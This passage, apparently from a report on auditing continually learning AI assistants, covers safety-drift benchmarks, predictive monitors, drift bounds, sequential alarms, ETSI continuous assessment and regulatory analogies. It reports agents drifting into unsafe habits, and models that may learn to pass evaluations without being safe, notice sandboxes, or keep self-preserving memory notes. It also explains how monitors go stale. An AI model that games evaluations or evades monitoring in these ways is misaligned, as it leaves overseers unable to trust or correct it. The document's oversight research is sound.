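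*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) searched for task histories that would make an assistant less safe, instead of sampling typical ones. A personal assistant did ordinary tasks and updated its instructions, memory or tools as it went. The researchers then switched off learning and gave the assistant safety tests. An automated search repeatedly rewrote the tasks, without making them openly harmful, to find cases where the assistant failed a test that a copy that had not learned passed.

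In the histories the search found, the learners failed 316 of 720 tests and the twins failed none. The twins' perfect score is partly a result of the search, which favoured tests that the twin passed. Across all the candidate tasks the search tried, the learners failed 32% of the time and the twins 24%. Neither comparison estimates the risk in ordinary use, and Das and colleagues warn that the histories they found may not be representative. The results do show that harmless requests can leave an agent with lasting unsafe habits. For example, one agent wrote itself a tool that hid private details only when that option was switched on, though it should have hidden them by default.

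Other researchers have followed safety over hundreds of updates. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three models went through 500 steps of self-training, and their refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points, to 70–75%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reused its experience of harmless web tasks for over 800 steps. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level, but a three-point rise in one experiment is weak evidence of a general trend.

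Today's agents are also not very good at learning, which limits all of these results, because a test that finds no problems in a weak learner might find some in a successor that learns better. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that systems with dedicated memory did worse than ones that simply kept earlier experience in the context window.

### Forecasting where one instance is heading

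*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that takes the history so far and returns the probability that a chosen pattern will appear now or within the next *k* steps. For the coding assistant, the pattern might be complying with more than 5% of malware requests, and *k* might be 50 sessions. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that about a fifth of the instances given a 20% chance of showing the pattern go on to show it.

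Most of the evidence so far covers much shorter periods. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats an agent's work on a task as a series of moves between safety states, and estimates from past runs how likely each state is to end in a violation. Its monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms in 11.8% of safe cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gave language models the innocent-looking early steps of 1,000 action sequences that led to misconduct, and the models were poor at recognising the risk. Neither paper tested whether a monitor can predict what an assistant will have learned in three months' time.

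Even if a monitor could match *SafetyDrift*'s accuracy over a period of months, it would raise many false alarms. If 1% of a million assistants were going to become unsafe, it would flag about 9,500 of them along with 117,000 safe ones, so about one flag in 13 would be correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which instances to test, but not for deciding which to shut down.

If a system learns through memory, its stored memories should help forecast its behavior. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when one agent was given another's accumulated memory, it moved about 60% of the way toward the donor on a set of personality tests.

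### When small differences grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that could defeat this whole approach. The first is sensitivity to the starting state. A monitor works only if instances in similar states, with similar experience, go on to behave similarly. In a chaotic system they don't. A small initial difference δ₀ grows approximately as

δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

where *t* is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference between two assistants doubles every week. A measurement error of 0.1% then grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would buy only ten more weeks. Weather forecasters have the same problem, even though they know the equations well.

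Small differences can also grow in fixed models while they generate text. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and ran the model without random choices. The resulting paths separated in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. This isn't evidence about learning, because the weights never changed and nothing carried over to another session.

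*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes thirteen agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 that started with identical workspaces on the same simulated island. The island reset every hour, but the agents' notes and programs persisted, and after 30 hours they had taken up different activities. This doesn't prove that the learning process is chaotic, since random word choice alone could have separated the agents. An auditor can test for chaos more clearly by copying one instance, changing a single note in the copy, and running both with the same random seeds. If ever smaller changes lead to equally large differences a month later, more precise measurement won't make it possible to predict what an instance will be like by then.

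An auditor may be able to predict how a population of instances will change even when individual instances are unpredictable. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) found that a group of agents specialised to a similar degree with each new seed, but different agents became the specialists. Likewise, an auditor might be able to predict that 2% of assistants will stop refusing malware requests without knowing which ones. That prediction is enough to hold back a release, but it doesn't help the operator decide which customer's assistant to pause.

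### More than one stable outcome

The second obstacle is that a learning system may have several attractors, stable patterns that similar histories lead to and that the system doesn't easily leave. Suppose the coding assistant runs a security scanner, finds bugs, notes that the scanner is useful and keeps running it. Another assistant's scanner breaks in the first week. That assistant works without one, hears no complaints, notes that scanning is unnecessary and never scans again. Each habit reinforces itself. If no simulated history includes the breakdown, every run ends well and the auditor never sees the second habit.

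*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) similarly reports that when a model talks to itself at length, the conversation settles into an end state typical of that model, and reaches a comparable one with other random seeds. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) finds that when a model gets stuck repeating the same text, the loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. Automatically adjusting the randomness removed exact loops, but the text was no more coherent than with the best fixed setting, because the repeated text was still in the context. By analogy, an operator would have to correct the assistant's notes about the scanner, not just make the assistant vary its behaviour.

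Two histories that start almost identically and separate exponentially are enough to prove sensitivity, and one history that settles into bad behaviour is enough to prove that a bad attractor exists. No finite set of clean runs can rule out either problem, because the next history may pass through a state that none of the others reached. Even with only ten kinds of session, there are 10⁶¹⁵ possible sequences of 615 sessions.

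An auditor needs a rule for deciding when behaviour has settled. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) sets four criteria in advance and calls a pattern attractor-like only if it meets at least three.

The lack of proof matters less for ordinary use, because the auditor needs a low probability of harm, which random histories can bound. The bound may still be too loose. If the scanner breaks down in the first week for one user in 2,000, there is a 74% chance that this never happens in 600 simulated histories, but it would happen to about 500 of a million real users. The bound does not apply to an attacker, who chooses the history, so it makes sense to combine random histories with a deliberate search like the one by Das and colleagues.

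### Whether simulated months can replace real ones

A more practical objection, mentioned earlier, is that simulated memories lack the long chain of causes behind real ones. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* explains why this matters for safety. A six-month-old memory contains the notes that survived because the assistant kept finding them useful, rewrote them and built others on top of them. A note that encourages later sessions to preserve it is more likely to survive, but this advantage may take more work to show up than the entire audit budget allows. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear real example.

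This objection is strong against memories that somebody writes in one go. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that many benchmarks supply a finished history and ask questions about it. They can test whether a system uses a record, but usually not whether it learned anything during the test. The objection is weaker against a sandbox in which the system's own actions produce the memory, although a model playing a programmer there still has no ageing codebase, colleagues or real deadline.

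Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that a system may behave differently once it recognises the sandbox. Memory could make this worse. If an assistant notes in week two that its user seems to be simulated, it will have that note at every later checkpoint. Auditors should search the memory stores for such notes and run the same tests on memories from consenting users. If real six-month-old memories cause failures on 4% of requests and simulated ones on 1%, the simulation is missing something important that leads to failures in real use.

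Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that testing should start now, with systems that learn through context and memory. It is an empirical question how common chaos and bad attractors are, and these systems are the easiest place to study it because auditors can copy, read and reset what the systems have learned. Otherwise, auditors would first encounter both problems in models that change their own weights.

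### Update rules that are easier to test

Developers can also choose learning methods that make the auditor's job possible. One option is a contractive update rule, which pulls nearby states together. Let *U*(*z*, *e*) be the state that results when an instance in state *z* has experience *e*. The rule is contractive if, for some *c* below 1,

|*U*(*z*, *e*) − *U*(*z*′, *e*)| ≤ *c* |*z* − *z*′|

for any two states *z* and *z*′. With *c* = 0.9, two assistants that have the same experience lose over 99% of their initial difference within 44 updates. If their experiences differ, and this adds at most *d* to the gap at each update, two assistants that started out the same can never be more than *d*/(1 − *c*), or 10*d*, apart. A developer could approximate this by shrinking everything an adapter has learned by 10% before each day's training.

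But useful lessons fade as well. After 44 updates, less than 1% of a lesson's original effect remains unless new experience renews it. Fine-tuning experiments on refusals have also shown that a small difference in the weights can produce a large difference in behaviour, so the auditor still has to run the tests.

Another option is to limit how much an instance may learn before someone examines it again. In the worked design, the simulated histories end after 615 sessions, so the audit supports no claim about an assistant with 2,000. The operator could stop the assistant from learning after 615 sessions or return it to an earlier snapshot. A limit in sessions makes more sense than one in months, because a heavy user may fit six months' worth of sessions into three weeks.

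An operator can also check each update before accepting it, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that stricter acceptance rules cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly by accepting fewer updates of any kind. The stricter rules were no better at predicting which updates would help on new tasks. *DoppelVet* (2026) reports a larger reduction over ten generations of self-updates, from 47.41% of runs accepting a harmful update without checks to 0.86% with its method. The method still kept about 90% of the opportunities for safe updates. However, its score for telling safe updates from unsafe ones ranged from 0.97 on one test set to 0.69 on another, where 0.5 is chance, so a developer would need to measure this for its own product before relying on the check.

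Finally, the operator can pause learning or roll it back when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. A pause prevents further change but doesn't undo what the assistant has already learned, so the operator should test the paused instance before letting it resume work. At *SafetyDrift*'s false-alarm rate, more than a tenth of healthy assistants would stop learning, and a company whose customers pay for an assistant that improves with use may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that all these measures are voluntary, and that market pressure and concern for reputation will persuade only some developers to adopt them.

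## Measuring drift and deciding when to audit again

An audit can become outdated even if nobody changes the model. The grocery delivery company Instacart was using machine learning to predict whether a shop would have an item in stock when the pandemic began in March 2020 and customers cleared the shelves of toilet paper and eggs. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. Engineers started training on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and refreshed the predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure had recovered only to about 85%. Instacart itself wrote that the model's design made it hard to keep up with the changes in stock.

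*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a costlier case. The property company Zillow didn't adjust its house-buying algorithm to a changing market, and lost $304 million before shutting the system down in November 2021.

The same could happen to a million identical coding assistants. If someone finds a security hole in a popular library, every copy starts to fail on requests where it recommends that library, even though its weights still match the audited hash.

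### Separating changed inputs from a changed system

To find out why failures have increased, an auditor needs two things from the day of the audit: the original test requests and an unchanged reference copy of the system, including its settings and any memory it had. The auditor then runs old and new requests on both systems. Suppose the failure rates are:

| | Requests from the audit | Requests from this month |
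|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 1% | 4% |
| Instance in use | 1% | 9% |

The failure rate in real use has risen by 8 percentage points. The reference copy hasn't changed, so the rise in its failure rate from 1% to 4% must come from the new requests. The other 5 points are the difference between the two systems on this month's requests, so they come from what the instance has learned. An auditor who repeated only the original tests would have seen no change.

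An auditor can't completely separate changes in an instance from changes in its inputs, because the instance influences the requests it receives. If programmers discover that their assistant gives way when they object, they will object more often, and the auditor will count some of those extra objections as changed inputs.

*RADE* (2026) likewise recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh set. It also measures drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person, for the same request. A difference may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests for someone to review. It would also miss an assistant that answers the same requests as before but now writes insecure code.

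The grader can change too, since a provider may update an AI judge without notice. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, sets aside some human-graded items, called anchors, and has the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. The product can't affect the anchors, so if their grades change, the judge has changed. In one experiment, Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model. With 200 anchors and one regrading after every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one regrading after every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

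Human graders cause the same problem. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined partway through, so the raw scores stayed flat, but scores adjusted for the reviewers rose by 0.53 standard deviations. They could make that adjustment only because the reviewers' batches overlapped. An auditor who changes graders should therefore have the old and new ones grade some of the same answers.

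### The drift bound

An auditor might hope to skip the repeat tests by showing that an instance has hardly changed. For a given request, let *P* be the distribution of outputs at the time of the audit and *Q* the distribution now. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs *A*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

Suppose the assistant used to answer a certain request with secure code 90% of the time, insecure code 2% of the time and a refusal 8% of the time, and now does so 85%, 5% and 10% of the time. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (5 + 3 + 2)/2, or 5 percentage points. No type of response can have become more or less common by more than this distance, and insecure code has become 3 points more common.

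This always holds, because the failing outputs are one of the sets that *A* can be. On any request, the probability of failure can rise by at most the distance. Averaging over requests gives

failure rate now ≤ failure rate at the audit + *e*

where *e* is the average distance over the requests in question. The bound is attractive because it holds for every definition of failure, including ones that nobody had thought of at the time of the audit.

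But this bound is often too loose to be useful. If the audited failure rate is 0.1% and the auditor knows only that drift is below 1%, the auditor can guarantee only that the failure rate is below 1.1%, eleven times the audited rate. For a million assistants that together handle 10 million requests a day, the guaranteed maximum rises from 10,000 failures a day to 110,000. Drift probably wouldn't consist entirely of new failures, but the bound has to cover the case where it does.

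A tighter guarantee requires a more precise measurement of drift. If both systems run without randomness, *e* is the share of requests on which their outputs differ. If the outputs match on 300 random requests, the zero-failure bound puts *e* below 1%. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no differences, as many requests as the original audit used. The comparison still takes less work than the audit because a computer can check whether two texts match, so nobody has to grade them.

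Exact matching is strict, though. An instance that has learned to begin every answer with "Sure" has an *e* of 100%, even if the code it writes is unchanged. If the auditor ignores wording and records only whether each answer passes, the bound gives no more information than a direct comparison of failure rates. So the bound is most useful for instances that have learned very little, or for update rules that limit how far output probabilities can move.

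Even a strict limit on how much each update changes the model may not limit total drift for long. *MMLA* (2026) proves that if each update moves the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most κ, the total variation distance after *K* updates is at most *K*√(κ/2). With κ = 0.0002, each update adds one percentage point to this bound. After 100 updates the bound reaches 100%, the largest possible distance, and so guarantees nothing. The actual drift may be far smaller because some updates cancel others, so it is better to compare the current version directly with the audited one.

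Changes in the inputs can also weaken the guarantee. If one request in 20 now concerns a library that didn't exist at the time of the audit, the auditor has to add 5 percentage points, and the guarantee becomes 6.1%. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) states more generally that after the inputs drift, no method can certify the same level of risk without an assumption connecting the old inputs to the new ones.

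### Alarms that allow for repeated looking

Most operators will have to keep testing. Suppose one runs a weekly test that has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated forever. In Li's experiments, a standard test rerun after every new observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

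The simplest correction is to divide the error rate among the checks. With 52 checks a year and a 5% limit overall, each check gets about 0.1%. The operator has to decide the number of checks in advance.

Li uses a method without that restriction, which works like a series of bets. Suppose the audit found a failure rate of at most 1%, and the auditor wants to know if it has risen to about 5%. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar. Each failed test multiplies it by 5, and each passed test multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the failure rate is still 1%, each bet multiplies the money by 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96, or 1, on average, so the auditor expects no profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every test, indefinitely, and raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising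 a false one. If the failure rate has risen to 5%, the alarm takes about 90 tests on average.

With this kind of test, Li's false-alarm rate was 3%. An operator who tracks several measures needs a higher threshold. Li tested five scores in both directions, which made ten tests, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm, so the threshold was 10/0.1, or $100. A higher threshold also delays real alarms, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as the central problem of monitoring.

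A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still overwhelm an operator with many learners. Suppose the operator checks each of a million assistants once a day, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a person needs half an hour to investigate each one, the work requires 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time staff. Over a year, about 31% of healthy assistants would set off at least one false alarm. If 200 assistants had really drifted and the check caught 90% of them, only about 15% of the day's alarms would be genuine.

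Rechecking the flagged assistants with fresh tests helps a lot. If the two results are independent, about one false alarm a day remains, along with 162 of the 180 genuine alarms. But the results may not be independent if something harmless about an instance, such as an unusual naming style in its memory, causes the grader to make the same mistake every time.

If false alarms are independent, their daily total should stay close to 1,000, so 1,500 alarms in one day would almost certainly have a common cause. One check covers all identical copies, so checking them daily at the same error rate would give a false alarm about once every three years.

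### What should trigger a new audit

| Trigger | When it calls for an audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A set time has passed | A heavy user's instance may change a great deal before the date |
| Version | The operator changes the weights, prompt or software | It misses changed inputs and changes that nobody logged |
| Amount learned | An instance passes a set number of sessions, notes or updates | One bad note can matter more than a thousand good ones |
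| Measured drift | Recurring tests exceed a limit | It catches only what the tests cover |
| Incident | Someone reports a serious failure | The harm has already happened, and users may not notice others |

A new version is an obvious reason to audit identical copies again, but Zhang and Esposito's results suggest it shouldn't be the only one. Most of the change in their agent's overall score occurred between the deployments listed in its change log. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the previous deployment. The cause could be an unlogged settings change, a change the vendor made to the model without renaming it, or a shift in the mix of interviews, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

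They also estimated how long an evaluation stays useful. If *V* is the variance in the estimate of the agent's quality just after an evaluation, and unexplained changes add *q* each week, the variance after *s* weeks is *V* + *qs*. After about five weeks without an evaluation or a deployment, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest deployment had happened. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, so five weeks is no rule for other products. The method carries over better than the number. When sampling error is small, the best interval between evaluations is approximately

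√(2*c* / (κ*q*))

where *c* is the cost of an evaluation and κ here measures how much uncertainty costs the firm. If *q* is four times as large, the firm should evaluate twice as often.

For instances that keep learning, the amount learned is a better trigger for a new audit than the date, as with the limit of 615 sessions in the simulated histories. The audit can happen sooner if measurements show that the instance has drifted from the audited version. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) concludes from simulations that the main difficulty with gradual drift is pacing the checks. It also uses cooldowns, which are waiting periods after a major intervention, so that the operator doesn't retrain repeatedly as old conditions return.

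The operator of the coding assistants could combine all five triggers. It could run automated tests on every update, audit a new random sample of instances each quarter, and pause each instance's learning at 615 sessions until the instance passes a test. A confirmed drift alarm or a serious incident would start an audit immediately. Laws and certification schemes may add other triggers.

### Continuous assessment under ETSI TS 104 008

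*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), published by the European standards body ETSI, replaces the single audit with a repeating cycle that uses several of these triggers. ETSI presents it as a way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, though the Act doesn't require this method.

The provider first collects the requirements that apply to its system. It then turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds, and writes these into a file that software can read, along with how often to measure each one. The people who will rely on the results approve this file at the start, and again whenever the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. After that, each cycle has four steps:

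1. Software collects evidence, such as logs, test results and the weights in use.
2. It compares the measurements with the thresholds.
3. It reports the results and updates the system's conformity status.
4. The provider corrects any problem, and the next cycle checks whether the correction worked.

An assessment cycle can start on a schedule or in response to a system update, data drift, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. The provider must also run an assessment every time it deploys a new model. If a result misses its threshold, the system's status must be adjusted or revoked. The provider can assess itself or give the evidence to an outside assessor. A certification body could also connect its software to the evidence and issue a "living certificate", which it renews or withdraws as results arrive.

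ETSI works through an invented example of a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. The provider measures drift every day with the population stability index, which compares the share of data in each category at training, *aᵢ*, with the share now, *bᵢ*:

Σ (*bᵢ* − *aᵢ*) ln(*bᵢ*/*aᵢ*)

If groceries rise from half of all orders to three quarters, the index is about 0.27. In ETSI's example, the index is also 0.27 and the limit is 0.20, so the system becomes temporarily non-conformant and the provider has eight days to retrain it on recent data. But the index measures only changes in the inputs, so the forecasts might still be accurate at 0.27, and a model that had itself changed could score zero.

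The procedure also depends heavily on the thresholds, which the provider proposes. In another of ETSI's examples, a customer-support assistant is allowed to reveal personal data in up to 0.5% of its outputs and log entries, and it passes with 0.3%. At 10 million outputs a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 30,000 leaks a day from a system that passed. An auditor should therefore convert each threshold into an expected number of failures before approving it.

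ETSI sets up the assessment separately for each system, though providers can reuse much of the work for similar ones. With a million learning instances, the provider has to decide what counts as one system. It seems most workable to treat the released model and its update rule as the system and to measure a sample of instances. The approved file should also specify how much learning counts as a significant change, or nobody will know when a review is due.

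### Runtime assurance

Experts convened by Singapore in 2026 set out a related principle for AI agents, called runtime assurance. An agent's accumulated state and actions should continue to satisfy the properties validated before deployment, even as its inputs and surroundings change. The operator should be able to tell when an agent has drifted from those properties and correct it before it does harm.

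The principle divides the work among several parties. Developers check new information before it enters long-term memory and save checkpoints so that operators can roll the memory back. The organisation that uses the agent sets the limits at which someone must intervene. Cloud platforms keep sessions apart and clear each session's state when it ends. Monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports about itself.

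Runtime assurance covers agents with memory better than checking the model version does, because it applies to everything the agent has accumulated. But it doesn't specify how much drift is acceptable. An auditor still needs something like ETSI's thresholds, and a reason to believe they are strict enough.

### Objections to monitoring learners

One objection is that the instance can learn from the tests themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model under continuous evaluation may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe.

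The usual precaution is to pause learning during the tests, as in the simulated histories, or to test a copy and then delete it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes stricter precautions. Only a separate offline evaluator loads the hidden test cases, the scores never enter the prompts that propose or accept changes, and the researchers use the final set of tests only once.

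That last precaution matters because information can leak through the operator's choices even if the instance never sees a test. An update with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the operator tries 20 such updates, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The operator should therefore test the chosen update again on new requests.

Monitors can also become outdated as the system changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a drift detector with thresholds set on GPT-4o mini did not transfer to other models. In one experiment, even the conversations that were supposed to be stable got worse from the first turn, which left no healthy period to use as a baseline. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a way to audit and repair safety classifiers as their traffic changes. The paper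 tests this by adding one kind of harmful request at a time to recorded traffic, and states that drift in live use remains untested.

Auditors can check whether a monitor has become less reliable by planting known failures and counting how many it catches. If it caught 90 out of 100 at release and catches 60 now, they shouldn't take a lack of alerts as evidence that the instance is behaving well. They can then recalibrate the monitor against human grades. They shouldn't recalibrate it to treat the instance's current behaviour as normal, because that would hide the drift it is supposed to detect. Models that forecast an instance's future behaviour need the same checks.

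Privacy is harder to protect. ETSI counts users' inputs and the system's outputs as evidence, and in the personal-data example the provider keeps this evidence for 180 days. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers watched recordings of real people applying for jobs. A programmer might reasonably object to an auditor reading six months of conversations to check whether the assistant has changed.

Much of the monitoring doesn't require this. As with tests of memory, the operator can run standard requests inside the customer's own system and export only whether each answer passed. The answers should stay there because they may repeat private details from memory.

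The reports can also include deliberate noise. Suppose each assistant reports its true result half the time and a random pass or fail otherwise. If 1% of the assistants are failing, about 25.5% will report a failure. From a million such reports, the operator can estimate the true share to within about 0.2 percentage points, without learning the result for any particular customer. The customer's own system still has access to the true result and can pause the assistant if it fails.

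These methods can detect changes in the system but not in its inputs, because they use standard requests rather than the ones users now make. To detect changed inputs, the operator needs samples from users who consent, or indirect evidence such as complaints. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This fits the improvement in the scores, but complaint counts are only supporting evidence.

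The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what each instance learned. Like the chain of update records described earlier, these logs would help an auditor trace a failure to its cause, but they would also contain private data. The operator can reduce the privacy risk by keeping each log with the customer and opening only the entries related to a failure.

It also proposes separating the parts that learn from the parts that implement safety. Ordinary training does not separate them, but a developer could put a fixed filter after the assistant and let only the assistant learn. The auditor could then use the filter's hash to check that it has not changed.

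The filter would still need new tests as the assistant changed. Suppose the filter blocks 95% of malware, and the assistant goes from writing malware in response to 0.1% of requests for it to 10%. Even if the filter works as well as before, the share of these requests that produce malware the filter misses rises from 0.005% to 0.5%. The assistant may also learn to write code unlike anything in the filter's original tests, so the auditor has to test the assistant and filter together.

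## How medicine, aviation and machinery rules treat systems that learn

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and machinery were approving products that change long before anyone sold a coding assistant, and all of them allow a product's software to change. A manufacturer that retrains a model can usually sell the new version if somebody checks it against agreed criteria. Products that change themselves between checks are harder to regulate, and the three fields treat them differently.

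| | What receives approval | Changes that need no new approval | What forces a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | One version of a device, with an optional plan for later versions | Minor changes, and planned changes that pass the plan's tests | A significant change that is outside the plan or fails its tests |
| EU medical devices | The device, the maker's quality system, or both, depending on risk | Changes with no effect on safety, performance or conditions of use | For high-risk devices, a change that could affect any of these |
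| Aircraft | A type design, including its software | Minor changes under agreed procedures | A major change to the design |
| EU machinery, under the new Regulation | A type, a single machine or the maker's quality system | Changes that the maker planned for and assessed | A change that affects the approved type, or an unplanned one that creates a need for new protective measures |

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

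The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices before sale, and again before changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months could need a new application each time. To avoid this, the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. Congress later added these plans to the law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers every type of device, with or without AI.

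The current advice for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. Like FDA's December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each specific change and the performance that the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
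- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

Plans are optional. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 version, FDA staff explained how a manufacturer with an authorised plan should handle an update. The manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change, and whether the change followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. If so, the manufacturer records its analysis and releases the update without asking FDA again. If not, the ordinary rules apply, which usually means a new application.

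One example in the guidance is patient monitoring software, a version of which FDA had described in 2019. The software analyses the heart, blood-pressure and oxygen signals of a patient in intensive care, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software remains at least as good at detecting instability. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go straight into use. The manufacturer then finds that another version can warn staff 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable. This version may well be a better product, but FDA has to review it because the plan covers detection, not prediction.

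The protocol's statistics matter as much as its pass mark. Suppose the plan requires the manufacturer to show, with 95% confidence, that the software detects more than 90% of unstable episodes, and a retrained model detects 92% of them in a test. If the test has 1,000 episodes, the lower confidence bound is about 90.6% and the update passes. If it has only 300, the bound is 89.4% and the update fails. A plan that gave only the 90% figure would let the manufacturer release the model after either test. It would also let through a model whose true detection rate was below 90% but which scored higher by chance.

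### Devices that update themselves

None of this requires a person to approve each update. The FDA guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, often called continuous learning, so American medical rules don't assume fixed weights. A plan should specify whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they are global (every device gets the same change) or local (devices change differently to suit a particular hospital or patient). Global and local updates are close to the central and separate learners described earlier.

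Local learning is much harder to cover under such a plan because the evidence has to come from each site. A hospital that sees two unstable episodes a day needs 500 days to collect the 1,000 in the example. A monitor that updated itself monthly would have changed about 16 times by then. The manufacturer could pool data from many hospitals, but that would test the update rule's average performance and could miss a monitor that had learned something dangerous at an unusual hospital. A plan for local learning therefore needs either a lot of local data or a tight limit on what the device can learn.

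The requirement that modifications be "specific" is another obstacle. A maker of alarm software can say in advance that it will retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The maker of a general coding assistant could list "learns the team's naming style", but "learns whatever makes programmers accept its suggestions" is too vague for anyone to assess.

The FDA also has a rule that limits gradual decline. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. FDA staff said that if the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version the agency cleared before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a device could lose a little accuracy through permitted updates, a second device could match the weakened version and lose a little more, and so on. An auditor can get the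 same protection by comparing each retrained model with the last fully audited version.

A device can have a plan for automatic updates without learning in use. In 2019 FDA wrote that the AI devices it had authorised so far typically had algorithms that manufacturers locked before sale. Manufacturers can use a change control plan simply to release locked versions more often, which is far easier to defend than self-updating. An auditor therefore can't infer from the number of authorised plans how many devices learn by themselves.

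European assessors are more sceptical. Notified bodies, the mostly private organisations that assess medical devices under EU law, must approve any change to a high-risk device that could affect its safety or performance. Their association, Team-NB, adopted a questionnaire on AI in 2024 that treats devices that learn in the field as generally not certifiable, unless the manufacturer ensures that the device keeps operating safely within the range the manufacturer validated.

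That exception could cover many simple devices. Suppose an insulin pump learns one number for each patient, the dose per gram of carbohydrate, and can't move it outside fixed limits. The manufacturer can test the pump at both limits and at many points between them, so it doesn't much matter which value a patient's pump ends up with. A neural network with a billion adjustable weights has no such range to test. Limiting each weight wouldn't solve this, as the fine-tuning experiments showed.

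The American and European approaches therefore suit different kinds of learning system. The FDA's plan suits one whose manufacturer knows what it wants to change and can test each result, while the notified bodies' exception suits one whose manufacturer has already covered every state the device can reach. A system with open-ended learning would be hard to fit under either.

### Why aviation authorities start with frozen models

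An aviation authority approves a type design, and aircraft built to that design share the approval. For software, engineers write down what each function must do, trace every requirement to lines of code and test whether the code meets it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, explain why this process fails for neural networks even when the weights are fixed. Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight. The standard check that tests have exercised all the code is also meaningless, because every input uses every neuron to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

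The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses machine learning through "learning assurance", which its March 2024 concept paper defines as planned and systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must also perform well enough on new data and cope with disturbances. Developers have to document where their data came from and show that it represents the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, training takes place offline, and the assessment focuses on the static model that will run on board.

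At first, EASA will accept even these static models only in less critical software. Aviation rates software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (potentially catastrophic) to level D (minor). EASA will limit models trained on labelled examples to levels C and D, and models trained on unlabelled data to level D.

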